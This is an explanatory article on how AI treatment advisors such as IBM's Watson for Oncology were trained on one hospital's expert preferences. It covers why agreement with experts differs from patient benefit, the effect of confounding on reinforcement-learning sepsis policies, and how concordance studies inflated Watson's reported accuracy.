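# Validating AI advisors trained on one institution's expert preferences

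## How an advisor learns from a few experts

Clinical decision support systems are programs that help doctors choose tests and treatments. Some of them are advisors, which recommend a course of action but leave the decision to a person. To train an advisor, developers must choose a training target for each case, which is the answer the advisor should learn to give. They can base this answer on published research, on what later happened to real patients, or on the opinions of a few experts.

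Watson for Oncology, which IBM sold to hospitals in the 2010s, learned to recommend cancer treatments from the opinions of physicians at a single hospital, Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York. An advisor's home institution is the hospital whose experts supply its training target. When Watson contradicts a doctor in Seoul or Copenhagen, its advice may reflect better medicine, a habit of the New York hospital, or one side of an unsettled dispute among specialists. The doctor cannot tell which from the recommendation alone. Researchers have studied Watson for Oncology more than any comparable system. *Leveraging artificial intelligence to support surgical oncology multidisciplinary team decision-making*, a systematic review from July 2026, counts 26 evaluations in five countries.

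### How doctors choose a cancer treatment

For a common cancer, an oncologist usually starts from a guideline. To write one, a panel of specialists reviews the clinical trials and lists acceptable treatments by tumor type, stage and other features of the patient. Many American doctors use the guidelines of the National Comprehensive Cancer Network (NCCN), an alliance of cancer centers. Other countries have their own, and hospitals sometimes use those of another country. Bumrungrad International Hospital in Thailand follows Japanese guidelines for stomach cancer, according to Scientific American's *IBM Pitched Its Watson Supercomputer as a Revolution in Cancer Care*. That article, a reprint of an investigation by the medical news site STAT, is dated 2016, but the reporters cite a 2017 conference, and Bio-IT World's *IBM Pitched Watson As A Revolution In Cancer Care. It's Nowhere Close* (2017)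 announced the investigation on September 6, 2017.

Harder cases go to a tumor board, or multidisciplinary team, where surgeons, oncologists, radiologists and other specialists meet to agree on treatment for individual patients. This takes a lot of the specialists' time, which is expensive. At Manipal Hospitals in India, a board of 20 physicians typically studied its cases for a week and then spent an hour discussing them. S.P. Somashekhar, a doctor there, told STAT that for every case the board discussed, it had no time for five others. Much of the commercial appeal of an automated advisor was that it could help with those other cases.

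Doctors also distinguish lines of treatment. First-line treatment is the initial therapy, and second-line and third-line treatments follow when the earlier ones fail. There is usually less evidence for later lines, because fewer patients reach them and those patients' previous drugs vary, which makes good trials harder to run. Specialists disagree more often about later lines, and guidelines tend to leave more to their judgment.

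### Three possible training targets

*Differential impact of cognitive computing augmented by real world evidence* (McNamara, Goldberg and colleagues, 2019) includes a test case of a 77-year-old woman with early breast cancer. Her small tumor had estrogen receptors and had not reached the lymph nodes, and a laboratory test put her risk of recurrence in the middle range. What should an advisor learn to recommend for her?

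A developer can train an advisor to recommend what chosen experts would. The developer describes the woman to the experts and records their answer, which depends on who they are. Watson for Oncology, which was trained in New York, recommended CMF, a combination of three chemotherapy drugs, but two breast cancer specialists at a referral center in Hackensack, New Jersey, chose hormonal therapy. If those two had trained the advisor, it would have learned a different answer from the same facts.

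A guideline can serve as the target instead. The developer writes the guideline as a decision tree, and the program follows the branches for the patient's age, stage and receptors until it reaches a treatment. *Challenges and perspectives in use of artificial intelligence to support treatment recommendations*, a 2024 review, describes OncoDoc, an early breast cancer system that worked this way and displayed the path it had followed. Oncoguide does the same for the Dutch colorectal cancer guidelines. Experts write guidelines too, so the program still depends on their judgment, but an outsider can check it against a public document.

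Guidelines and experts can disagree widely, even within one specialty. The systematic review *Use and accuracy of decision support systems using artificial intelligence* includes a comparison by Lin and colleagues, who trained models to predict a breast cancer tumor board's decisions. On the more aggressive of two readings of the recommendations, the best model identified 93 percent of the patients for whom the board advised chemotherapy and 89 percent of those for whom it did not. The NCCN guideline, applied in the same way, identified 97 percent of the first group but only 12 percent of the second, so an advisor that copied the guideline would have recommended chemotherapy for most of the patients for whom the board did not.

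The remaining target is the outcome of treatment, such as whether patients survived, whether the cancer came back and what side effects they had. For the 77-year-old, the developer would need records of many similar women, some treated with chemotherapy and some with hormonal therapy alone. McNamara and colleagues used such a database from the company Cota, with 14,917 breast cancer patients from 30 American cancer centers. It could show one-year and three-year survival for patients similar to a given patient.

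Asking a specialist which treatment to choose is much easier than learning from patient outcomes. Each woman gets one treatment, and nobody observes how she would have done on the other. Doctors tend to give chemotherapy to the fitter older patients, so a plain comparison of survival would make chemotherapy look better than it is. Few women with a tumor like hers die within three years in any case. Learning from outcomes also takes a lot of patients. Lynda Chin, who led a separate Watson project at MD Anderson Cancer Center in Houston, told STAT that even 10,000 lung cancer patients is "not a very big number" for finding which subgroups respond to what.

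### The training of Watson for Oncology

Watson was originally a question-answering program and became famous in 2011 when it won the television quiz *Jeopardy!* IBM and Memorial Sloan Kettering agreed to work together in 2012. MPR News' *IBM hopes its Watson will become doctor's sidekick* (2012) reported that the hospital was providing 1.5 million patient case histories, which would have been a plausible start for learning from outcomes.

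The hospital later told STAT that the team began with historical cases and was still using them in 2014, but that IBM then found "synthetic" cases more suitable. These were invented patients, meant to represent groups of real ones. STAT's *IBM's Watson supercomputer recommended 'unsafe and incorrect' cancer treatments, internal documents show* (2018) gives the hospital's two reasons: old records reflect old standards of care, and an invented case can list several acceptable treatments, whereas a real patient received only one course. Both are fair reasons if the aim is to reproduce current expert opinion. But invented patients have no outcomes, so the change left the system with no outcome data to learn from.

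The physicians first decided which facts about a patient mattered. A Korean hospital's list of what its doctors entered for colorectal cancer illustrates the result: age and sex, stage, earlier chemotherapy, certain gene mutations, whether a surgeon could remove the metastases, and a few other facts. Anything not on such a list, such as what the patient could afford, could not directly affect the recommendation.

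About two dozen Memorial Sloan Kettering physicians then prepared the cases and their answers across all the cancers, according to the 2017 investigation. Andrew Norden, then IBM Watson Health's deputy health chief, reported in internal slides in July 2017 that one or two doctors had trained the system for each type of cancer. The number of cases ranged from 106 for ovarian cancer to 635 for lung cancer, and nobody had consulted a statistician about how many were needed. In the same slides, Norden criticized some of the system's advice as unsafe.

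In each round of training, the software and the oncologists separately sorted the possible treatments for a case into three colors: green for recommended, orange (yellow or amber in some accounts) for alternatives worth considering, and red for not recommended. Where the colors differed, the physicians reviewed the case and their feedback went back into the system. Andrew Seidman, one of the lead trainers, described the process in a breast cancer symposium talk covered by Chief Healthcare Executive's *Watson for Oncology is Learning Daily, but Still Lacking Validation*. The team dreaded cases where one side had red and the other green, but disagreements between orange and green were the most common. Seidman estimated that the work took 5 to 7 minutes of a physician's time per case. Breast cancer training used more than 550 cases, so a single pass would take about 46 to 64 hours. The physicians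 made the final decision on each disagreement, and sometimes they decided that the software had been right and they had been wrong.

Published definitions of green differ. McNamara and colleagues, some of whom worked for IBM, define it as the approach that Memorial Sloan Kettering preferred. *Real world study for the concordance between IBM Watson for Oncology*, a Chinese hospital's evaluation, defines it as treatment supported by strong evidence. The preferred treatment often has strong evidence behind it, but in later-line treatment it may well not, and a user who took green to mean strong evidence would then have been misled.

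When a doctor asked for advice, the system searched published studies, some of them selected by Memorial Sloan Kettering, and displayed papers in support of its recommendation. This search was separate from the recommendation itself, which came from the training physicians had given the system. Taewoo Kang, a breast cancer surgeon in Busan, South Korea, saw the system recommend a taxane, a type of chemotherapy, for some patients whose cancer had not spread to the lymph nodes. Kang normally used taxanes only for patients whose cancer had spread to the nodes, and the supporting study was about those patients. He had no way to find out why the system had chosen the drug.

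Accounts differ on how much guidelines contributed to Watson's recommendations. *Early experience with Watson for oncology in Korean patients with colorectal cancer* lists both the NCCN guidelines and the hospital's database as sources of the candidate treatments, while Norden's slides attribute the recommendations to a few specialists' expertise "instead of" guidelines or evidence. Both could be roughly right if guidelines supplied many of the candidate treatments and the physicians decided which ranked highest. By 2018 IBM said it had added national guidelines for several cancers.

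Keeping the system current took the same manual labor. Mark Kris, the hospital's lead trainer, recalled that a single conference presentation had changed the treatment guidelines for metastatic lung cancer worldwide within a week. The system could not be updated that quickly, because somebody first had to enter the new literature and cases.

### A training session on bladder cancer

STAT's reporters sat in on one of these sessions in Manhattan, where five IBM engineers met with three oncologists from Memorial Sloan Kettering: a surgeon, a radiation specialist, and a specialist in chemotherapy and targeted drugs. Seidman led the hospital's side. Three is more than the one or two experts per cancer that Norden gave, so his figure may not count everyone who attended.

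Within minutes they reached the hard question of what the system should recommend when a patient's bladder cancer has persisted through six rounds of chemotherapy. One option was radical surgery to remove the bladder. Tim Donahue, the surgeon, said this seldom cures such patients and, in his experience, had not been associated with longer survival. Another option was more chemotherapy, this time with radiation. Marisa Kollmeier, the radiation oncologist, called this "the hard part of this whole game" and said, "We don't have a randomized trial to support every decision."

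The physicians still had to give the software a color, and they went on to do so for a series of scenarios. Some scenarios had a large body of evidence behind them. For many others, the evidence was weak or the right choice depended on what the patient wanted. In a clinic, a doctor can tell a patient that nobody knows and talk through the options, but the three-color scheme had no separate mark for such cases. A doctor in another country would see the same green whether it rested on large trials or on three colleagues' experience.

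Seidman was open about the hospital's influence and defended it as the product of vast experience. Later sessions were to add data on real patients from the hospital to reinforce what the physicians had already taught, without considering whether those patients had lived or died.

### What the buyers thought they had bought

Some client hospitals described Watson for Oncology inaccurately. K. Adam Lee, medical director of thoracic oncology at Jupiter Medical Center in Florida, said the staff told patients that it was like "a worldwide consultation". A nurse there listed Memorial Sloan Kettering as just one source alongside 300 journals, textbooks and a national clinical database. Robert Garrett, chief executive of the New Jersey hospital group Hackensack Meridian Health, believed the database showed how clinicians around the world treat colon cancer and which treatments had been most effective,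 but Watson for Oncology was not trained on outcomes.

IBM was always open about its partnership with Memorial Sloan Kettering, which its press releases celebrated as Watson's only trainer, but it was vaguer about what the training consisted of. Product information from February 2017 referred to "thousands of historical cases", and in 2018 John Kelly, a senior vice president, said at a company event that Watson had taken in all of the hospital's data, "historic patients and results". When STAT asked about bias from relying on one hospital, Deborah DiSanzo, who ran Watson Health, answered that the sheer amount of data removed it. IBM later said she had meant Watson in general. Even a buyer who knew about the New York hospital's role could overestimate it, because the advice was not the agreed view of the whole staff. Nigam Shah, a professor of biomedical data science at Stanford, called the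 advice the consensus of "a small subset of the entire brain trust."

These misunderstandings matter to anyone evaluating the system. A hospital that believes it has bought worldwide outcome data has good reason to defer when the advice conflicts with its own doctors' opinion. If it knows that the advice comes from a couple of colleagues in New York, it has reason to ask why they disagree with its doctors.

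### Spread and end of the product

By September 2017, more than 50 hospitals on five continents had agreements to use Watson for Oncology. Only two were in the United States, and much of the business came from India and Southeast Asia. Hospitals paid between $200 and $1,000 per patient, depending on how many Watson products they bought. In July 2018, IBM said the system covered 13 cancers. It also gave a combined figure of 230 hospitals and more than 84,000 patients for its oncology and genomics products, in a statement quoted in *Some Cancer Treatment Recommendations From IBM’s Watson Were Unsafe, Report Finds* (Morris, 2018). Some reports attributed that figure to Watson for Oncology alone.

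More than a dozen partners and clients had already stopped or cut back their Watson oncology projects by 2018, according to MM+M, a medical marketing magazine. In January 2022 IBM agreed to sell healthcare data and analytics assets from its Watson Health business to an investment firm, and it had left the business once the sale closed that June. The buyer's announcement, Francisco Partners (2022), names several products but not Watson for Oncology. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare*, a paper from July 2026, treats the advisor as part of the sale.

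### The same kind of target in language models

Large language models, which learn to produce text from huge collections of writing, now answer many of the questions that doctors once put to systems like Watson. Developers can use clinicians' judgments both to tune these models and to grade them. In tuning, clinicians write sample answers or mark the better of two, and the developer adjusts the model to produce more answers like those. In grading, clinicians set the standard for scoring the finished model. For example, HealthBench, a test that OpenAI released in May 2025, scores replies in 5,000 health conversations against criteria written by 262 physicians.

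Those physicians had practiced in 60 countries, so the habits of any one hospital should have far less influence than they did in Watson for Oncology. But the target is still what clinicians consider a good answer. The conversations are test cases, like the synthetic patients in New York, so there is nobody to follow up to see whether the advice worked.

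## Expert preference and patient benefit

An advisor that copies good doctors will usually give good advice, because good doctors usually choose treatments that help. But an advisor can copy doctors' choices perfectly and still fail to help patients.

Let x be the recorded facts about a patient, and s the site, here the home institution. D(x, s) is the treatment that the experts at that site choose. Y(a) is the outcome the patient would have under treatment a, scored so that higher is better. The 77-year-old woman with early breast cancer has two possible outcomes, Y(chemotherapy) and Y(hormonal), only one of which will occur.

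The best treatment for patients like her is the one with the highest average Y(a) among people with the same x. The gap between the training target and the goal is then:

gap = average Y(best treatment) − average Y(D(x, s))

If the experts always pick the best treatment, the gap is zero. Someone also has to decide how Y weighs an extra year of life against months of nausea, and D already reflects the experts' own weighting.

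Training only brings the advisor closer to D. An advisor that reproduces D on every case has the same gap as the experts, and it scores 100 percent when tested against their answers, however large the gap is. Gitau (2026), in *What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System to Be Right?*, makes the same point about programs that classify bone marrow cells. A program that learns from one annotator learns that person's version of the standard, and 94 percent accuracy against expert labels does not mean the program is right about the cells 94 percent of the time.

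### What averaging removes

Experts make some errors individually and share others. A doctor may be tired, or may have just seen a patient do badly on a drug. Averaging many doctors' preferences cancels most of the errors these cause, but it doesn't correct a mistaken belief that all the doctors hold.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that chemotherapy raises five-year survival by 2 percentage points for a certain type of patient, and that everyone agrees it is worth giving only for a gain above 3 points. The experts at one hospital share a bias that adds 3 points to their estimates of the gain. Their estimates are normally distributed around 5 points, with a standard deviation of 4. A single expert will then wrongly recommend chemotherapy about 69 percent of the time.

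If 16 such experts average their estimates, the standard deviation falls to 1 point, because the scatter of an average shrinks with the square root of the number of people. The averaged estimate is also closer to the truth, with mean squared error falling from 25 to 10. But the group makes the wrong recommendation more consistently, choosing chemotherapy about 98 percent of the time, and averaging hides the disagreement that might have warned somebody.

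### The case for learning from experts

In the investigation that Scientific American reprinted, Watson trainer Andrew Seidman defended training on expert preferences, calling the hospital's influence "a very unapologetic bias" and its doctors' experience "the next best thing to prospective randomized trials". Through such a system, a doctor who rarely sees a certain cancer could draw on the experience of colleagues who had treated thousands of patients.

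This argument holds only if many treatment decisions have no trial behind them, which is hard to dispute after the bladder cancer session. It also requires that experts have learned from long experience which treatments work, that a program can pass on what they know without losing much of it, and that patients do better when their doctors take expert advice.

Long before Watson, psychologists tested whether a program can pass on expert judgment. In *Man Versus Model of Man*, Goldberg (1970) reanalyzed ratings by 29 clinical psychologists, who had each read the personality questionnaire scores of 861 psychiatric patients and rated how psychotic, as opposed to neurotic, each patient seemed. For each psychologist, Goldberg built a formula that took a weighted sum of the 11 questionnaire scores. He chose the weights to reproduce that psychologist's ratings, without using the patients' actual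 diagnoses.

The formulas were generally more accurate than the psychologists they imitated. Goldberg measured accuracy as the correlation with the actual diagnosis, where 1 is perfect and 0 means no relationship. The typical psychologist scored 0.28 and the typical formula 0.31, and 86 percent of the formulas were more accurate than the psychologist they imitated. Even formulas built on a tenth of the cases were more accurate in 72 percent of the comparisons on the remaining cases.

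Goldberg's equations show where the improvement came from. The best possible weighted sum, fitted to the diagnoses themselves, scored 0.46. The typical psychologist's formula had a correlation of 0.68 with that best formula, which gives it a score of 0.68 × 0.46, or 0.31. The psychologist's actual ratings had a correlation of only 0.77 with the psychologist's formula, which lowered the 0.31 to about 0.24. Psychologists gained about 0.04 or 0.05 by noticing patterns that a weighted sum cannot express, but they lost more than that through inconsistency.

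Averaging all 29 psychologists worked better still, at 0.35. But their averaged formula correlated 0.72 with the best one, barely above the typical individual's 0.68. If the psychologists had misjudged the scores in different ways, averaging should have brought the correlation much closer to 1, so they must have shared most of their errors. The data support a 1965 warning by Lee Cronbach and Goldine Gleser, which Goldberg quotes, that a model will inherit any misconceptions its judges have in common.

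Dawes (1979), in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, examined what these formulas take from the expert. He and Bernard Corrigan replaced the expert's weights with random ones, keeping only the direction of each (a higher test score counts in a student's favor, for instance). They also tried giving every fact equal weight. The table shows how well each method's predictions correlated with actual outcomes. The last column gives the correlation on new cases for a formula fitted to actual outcomes.

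| Prediction | Expert | Model of the expert | Random weights | Equal weights | Fitted to real results |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| Student grades, judged at Illinois | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Student grades, judged at Oregon | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Later faculty ratings of students | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.38 |

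The experts' weights were no better than random ones. The experts did know which facts to look at and whether each one should raise or lower the prediction, and Dawes argued that their skill lies there. People are poor at combining the facts. The last column shows why developers might avoid outcome data when they have little of it. The fitted formula clearly did best only for the 861 psychiatric patients. The grade predictions used ten facts about each of 90 students, or nine students per fact, and Dawes said fitted weights need at least 15 or 20 cases per fact to beat equal ones.

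In a cancer example from the same paper, expert doctors examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, all of whom later died. The doctors coded specific features of each biopsy, then rated the overall severity of the disease. The overall ratings had practically no correlation with how long the patients lived, but a formula that combined the features and was fitted to survival did predict it. An advisor trained on the overall ratings would have learned nothing useful about survival, even though the doctors had coded the features that predicted it.

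None of these studies involved choosing a treatment. A predicted diagnosis or grade is easier to check than a treatment choice, because each case has one true answer that the researcher can look up. The studies support the claim that a program can imitate an expert with little effort and sometimes outperform them, but they cannot show that the expert's treatment choices were good.

### Do expert panels help patients?

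Some direct evidence comes from molecular tumor boards, panels of specialists who use the genetics of a patient's tumor to choose a treatment. A meta-analysis from June 2026 pooled 78 studies covering 9,195 patients, about half of whom received the therapy their board recommended. Its main measure is the hazard ratio, which compares the rate at which an event occurs in two groups. A ratio of 0.73 for progression means that, at any given time, cancers began growing or spreading at 73 percent of the rate in the comparison group.

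That was the result in the randomized trials, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 0.64 to 0.84. The ratio for death was 0.87, but the interval ran from 0.76 to 1.01, so the boards may not have extended life at all. Tumors were also 1.75 times as likely to shrink.

This is good evidence that expert panels know something about which treatments help patients, but it is weaker support for Watson for Oncology. The panels had genetic results and could match drugs to them, so part of the benefit may have come from the tests and the drugs. The panels also discussed real patients, whereas an advisor trained on invented cases has only the facts on its list.

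The retrospective studies, in which patients were not randomized, gave a much more favorable ratio for death, 0.62. But most of the non-randomized studies had a serious risk of bias. Patients who are well enough to wait for a genetic test and start a new drug would probably have lived longer anyway.

### What doctors cannot learn from experience

Seidman's defense holds only if experience has taught doctors what works. Kaul and Khurshid (2026) argue in *Position*, a conference paper on medical AI's neglect of treatment outcomes, that experience teaches doctors less than they think. A doctor who gives chemotherapy to a thousand women sees how they do with it, but never how the same women would have done with hormonal therapy. If most of them do well, they might have done equally well without the chemotherapy.

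In the bladder cancer session, Tim Donahue remarked that removing the bladder had not been associated with longer survival in his experience. He knew how his surgical patients had fared, but to know whether surgery helped, he would have needed to know how long those same patients would have lived without it. Acting on an expectation can also make it come true, as in Dawes's example of a waiter who expects a bad tip from certain customers, serves them carelessly and gets one.

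The argument is strongest for slow outcomes such as survival. When a drug raises a patient's blood pressure within minutes, the doctor has a fair idea of what would have happened without it. Doctors should therefore learn more from experience about side effects and immediate responses than about which of two drugs helps patients live longer. An advisor that learns from experts will have the same strengths and weaknesses.

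Kaul and Khurshid also counted how often researchers check medical AI against real outcomes. They started from a systematic review of 4,609 clinical evaluations of large language models, of which 789 at least nominally concerned treatment. In 702 of these, or 89 percent, the correct answer came from guidelines or human opinion. Only 180 of the evaluations focused on treatment and could be reused as benchmarks for other models. Of those 180, 16 used real outcomes, or about one in 290 of all the evaluations. The count shows that hardly anyone has measured the gap between expert preference and patient benefit, though it doesn't measure how good the models are.

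What doctors recommend on paper may also differ from what they do. In HealthBench Professional, a 2026 benchmark with criteria written by clinicians, about 86 percent of the criteria on clinical facts or decisions match a passage in a guideline or similar document. In large studies of actual care, doctors follow guidelines only 55 to 60 percent of the time. Some of that shortfall is surely ignorance or outdated training. But another study found that physicians may follow guidelines less when they treat their own relatives, so some of it could be judgment that doctors leave out of their written answers. If so, a developer who asks experts about written cases gets a version of D that is closer to the textbook than the one the experts' patients receive.

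One of the paper's examples favors experts over guidelines. An 87-year-old woman with heart failure had swollen feet, a side effect of diltiazem. She was taking furosemide for the swelling, and it lowered her potassium. Her physician recognized both side effects, stopped the diltiazem and reduced the furosemide, and she improved. When Kaul and Khurshid gave the case to OpenEvidence, an AI tool that draws its answers from medical literature, it recommended more furosemide. A single published success proves little, since doctors seldom write up their failures, but it suggests that replacing experts with guidelines would not ensure that patients benefit.

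A practical objection is that no hospital will use an advisor that contradicts guidelines and expert consensus. Kaul and Khurshid answer that medical evidence is full of controversy, which AI should help settle rather than pass on. They concede that most patient-record databases are not ready for large-scale training, and they ask for a gradual shift over years.

### What radiologists' grades missed

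Research on knee pain shows what a model can find when it learns from patients instead of experts. Radiologists grade knee arthritis on a standard scale that researchers developed decades ago in white British populations. Black patients in the United States report much worse knee pain than other patients with the same grade. The extra pain could come from causes outside the knee, such as stress, or from something inside the knee that the grade doesn't measure.

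Researchers trained a neural network on 25,049 knee X-rays to predict the pain each patient reported in the X-rayed knee, without using radiologists' grades. They then tested it on 1,295 other patients. The radiologists' grades accounted for 9 percent of the difference in pain between Black patients and others. The network's score, which came from the X-ray alone, accounted for 43 percent, so the images contained information about pain that the grades did not include.

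A network trained to copy the radiologists would have learned to leave it out. Even if it had matched their grades perfectly, it would have explained only about 9 percent of the difference. The choice of patients also mattered. When the researchers removed all Black patients from the training data, the actual network's advantage over the standard grade fell by about half.

The result is limited evidence about treatment. Patients already had the pain being measured when they were X-rayed, so the study did not need to estimate what would have happened under a different treatment. If surgeons used the network's score instead of the grade, the share of Black patients' knees potentially eligible for surgery would double from 11 to 22 percent, but the study could not show whether the extra operations would relieve pain. The researchers also could not say which features of the knee the network used.

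### Why outcome data can mislead

Learning from treatment outcomes is harder because doctors do not assign treatments at random. They give more treatment to the sickest patients, who are more likely to die with or without it. This is called confounding, where something that affects both the treatment and the outcome makes the treatment look better or worse than it is. A drug that saves lives could even appear to increase deaths.

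| Patients | Deaths with the drug | Deaths without it |
|---|---|---|
| Severe cases | 360 of 900 (40%) | 50 of 100 (50%) |
| Mild cases | 5 of 100 (5%) | 90 of 900 (10%) |
| Everyone | 365 of 1,000 (36.5%) | 140 of 1,000 (14%) |

The drug lowers mortality in both severe and mild cases. But doctors gave it to nine in ten severe cases and one in ten mild ones, so across all patients it seems to more than double the risk of death. If x includes severity, the program can compare treated and untreated patients within each group. Otherwise, it will learn to withhold a drug that works.

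Something similar may have happened with the "AI Clinician", an experimental advisor for treating sepsis, a condition in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. In *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, Komorowski, Celi and colleagues used reinforcement learning, a method that looks for the choices leading to the highest reward. They divided intensive care records into four-hour periods and sorted these into 750 patient states and 25 combinations of intravenous fluids and vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure). The reward depended on whether the patient survived. By the system's own estimate, its policy would lead to much higher reward than the doctors' actual decisions.

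Jeter, Josef and colleagues (2019), in *Does the “Artificial Intelligence Clinician” learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, noticed in the published results that a policy of giving no drugs at all also scored better than the doctors in most of the original team's 500 repetitions of the analysis. This is odd because nobody thinks leaving septic patients untreated is better than ordinary care.

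The critics blamed the scoring method, among other things. Nobody could try the policy on patients, so the evaluation gave the most weight to records where the doctor had done what the policy recommended. When doctors treated a very sick patient aggressively and the patient died, the death lowered the doctors' score, but it barely affected the policy's score if the policy would have recommended something different. The policy could therefore score well by disagreeing with doctors about the patients most likely to die.

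Jeter and colleagues rebuilt the system using 5,366 patients who had all received both treatments. In the case they show in detail, it recommended nothing for hours while the patient's blood pressure was below the usual target. They did not have the original code, and they used sicker patients and one-hour periods, so their version may have had faults the original lacked. But the no-drug result comes from the original paper.

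*Guidelines for reinforcement learning in healthcare* (Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues, 2019), which several of the AI Clinician's developers helped write, warns of the same problems. Severely ill sepsis patients may get fluids earlier than others and still do worse, so fluids would look harmful in a careless analysis. Usable evidence also shrinks quickly, because a patient's record is informative only if the doctor's whole series of decisions resembles the policy's. For one sepsis policy, a group of 3,855 patients gave an effective sample size of only a few dozen.

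More data does not remove confounding. Rhee (2026), in *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement*, tested five families of these algorithms on 44,894 stroke patients from a national registry. Earlier studies of this kind had reported that learned policies outperform physicians by 10 to 32 percent. Rhee found that the reward partly measured how ill patients had been at the start, so a policy could score higher because its patients were healthier. After he removed the part of the reward predictable from patients' initial condition, the policies' advantage was no longer distinguishable from zero.

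Developers have become more careful in their claims. *Optimization of glucocorticoid administration in patients with sepsis using reinforcement learning* (2026) describes its policy for steroid doses as "hypothesis generating" and says that its method cannot remove the bias in who received which treatment. Good average results can also hide poor performance in the cases where advice matters most. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026) checked one AI system's recommendations against the records of 6,928 sepsis patients. The recommendations were better than the original doctors' decisions overall but significantly worse in complex cases.

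### What each target can teach

Experts can teach an advisor which treatments are worth considering, which facts matter, and whether each fact counts for or against a treatment. They can do this even for a rare cancer or a new drug whose long-term results are years away, but their teaching cannot reveal a mistake that they all make.

Outcomes can reveal such a mistake, but only if the records contain the facts that guided the doctors' choices, and only for treatments that doctors have given to similar patients. Gottesman and colleagues therefore expect learning from past records to be more reliable for refining existing practice than for discovering new treatments. Randomized trials assign treatments by chance, so doctors' unrecorded reasons don't affect who gets which treatment. Kaul and Khurshid would train models mainly on patient records and then test whether the models can predict the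 results of completed trials.

The two kinds of target also combine well. In the Hodgkin's study, doctors supplied the features, and a model that weighted them using patients' survival predicted survival better than the doctors' overall judgment did. Memorial Sloan Kettering's physicians also decided which facts about a patient mattered for Watson, but they then supplied the answers as well.

Adding the hospital's own outcomes would have helped only to a limited extent. If every doctor at a hospital gives the same treatment to the same kind of patient, its records contain no evidence of how those patients would have done on another treatment. An advisor can learn that the shared practice is a mistake only from hospitals that treat such patients differently.

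## What agreement with experts shows

The usual test of Watson for Oncology did not involve patient outcomes. Hospitals compared its advice with their own doctors' decisions and reported the concordance, which is the share of cases where the two match:

concordance = cases that match ÷ cases compared

A hospital can quickly calculate how often an AI advisor agrees with its doctors, because the doctors' decisions are already on file. But it has to decide what counts as a match, which cases to include, and which version of the doctors' decision to use. In one well-known study, the agreement rate for the same patients ranged from 46 to 93 percent depending on these choices.

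### The Manipal breast cancer study

In *Watson for Oncology and breast cancer treatment recommendations*, Somashekhar, Sepúlveda and colleagues (2018) compared Watson's advice with that of the tumor board at the Manipal cancer center in Bengaluru, India. They reported 93 percent concordance across 638 breast cancers from 2014 to 2016, and suggested that Watson might help centers with few breast cancer experts. Four of the eleven authors worked for IBM or had retired from it.

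The board had made its decisions when the patients came in, but Watson's advice all dated from 2016. Treatments and guidelines had changed by then, so in 2016 the board did a second, blinded review of the cases that did not match. In an unsolicited referee report in *Journal Review*, Coiera (2018) pointed out that the result depended heavily on this second review and on counting Watson's orange "for consideration" treatments as matches. The table shows both effects. Its 62 percent figure comes from *Use and accuracy of decision support systems using artificial intelligence*.

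| Board decision used | Match with "recommended" only | Match with "recommended" or "for consideration" |
|---|---|---|
| Original decision | 46% | 73% |
| After the second look | 62% | 93% |

The orange list makes a match easier because it can hold several treatments, and the paper did not report how many. An advisor that listed four of six plausible treatments at random would include the board's choice two-thirds of the time. Coiera suggested reporting how far down the list the board's choice appears, as researchers do when they test search engines.

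The second look had a fair purpose, but it could only raise the concordance figure. The board reconsidered about 170 mismatches, and about 130 of them became matches. It did not reconsider the cases that already matched, where it might have moved away from Watson's advice. If it had done so in one in ten of them, the final figure would have been about 86 percent, not 93. This procedure would raise concordance even if the board chose at random. A board that chose between two treatments by tossing a coin would match any advisor half the time, and if it tossed again for the mismatches, concordance would rise to 75 percent.

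The researchers also left out four rare types of breast cancer because Watson had not been trained on them. That is reasonable for a test of the product, but it means the 93 percent figure does not apply to all breast cancer patients at the hospital.

Two senior oncology trainees read each record, picked out the facts Watson needed and typed them in. The paper did not report how often the two would have entered the same facts for the same patient. Coiera suspected that people had done the harder part of the job, finding and interpreting the information, and left Watson the easier part of matching it to a treatment. A hospital with less experienced staff might get different advice for the same patients.

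Coverage of the conference where the results were first presented mixed figures from the two rounds. Healio's *IBM Watson for Oncology platform highly concordant with physician recommendations* (2016) gave an overall concordance of 90 percent, with 79 percent for cancers that had not spread and 46 percent for those that had. No average of 79 and 46 can come to 90. The overall figure came from the second round and the subgroup figures from the first. A report in The Hospitalist ties the 79 percent to the board's original decisions, and weighting the subgroups by their 514 and 124 patients gives 73 percent, the overall first-round figure. IBM published both overall figures at the time.

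At the conference, Somashekhar also reported 68 percent concordance for triple-negative tumors, which lack all three of the receptors that guide drug choice, and 35 percent for HER2-negative ones. He attributed the difference to doctors having more treatments to choose from for HER2-negative tumors. In the 2018 paper, receptor status made no difference, but concordance was lower for stages I and IV than for II and III, and lower in most older age groups than in patients under 45. Coiera warned against reading much into such patterns, since the researchers had not designed the study to test them, but he thought the effect of age made sense. Doctors may hold back from aggressive treatment in an older patient with other illnesses, and Watson may not have done so.

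Somashekhar told reporters that the scope of the exercise "was not to determine who was more right or less right."

### Pooling the Watson studies

*A meta-analysis of Watson for Oncology in clinical application* (Zhou, Zeng and Li, 2021) pooled nine studies with 2,463 patients. Tumor boards chose a treatment from Watson's green list in 52.7 percent of cases. The figure was 81.5 percent with the orange list included, but that came from only eight of the studies, and the paper's breakdown by stage adds up to 84 percent. The cleanest comparison uses the seven studies that reported every category, because each category then covers the same patients.

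| Where the board's choice appeared | Patients | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Recommended (green) | 959 | 55.2% |
| For consideration (orange) | 503 | 28.9% |
| Not recommended (red) | 166 | 9.6% |
| Not among Watson's options | 110 | 6.3% |

The definition of a match also affects how cancers compare. Under the looser definition, agreement is similar for breast cancer (89 percent) and rectal cancer (90 percent), but under the stricter one it falls to 61 percent for breast cancer and only to 82 percent for rectal cancer. Stomach cancer has the lowest agreement under both definitions, at 58 and 30 percent.

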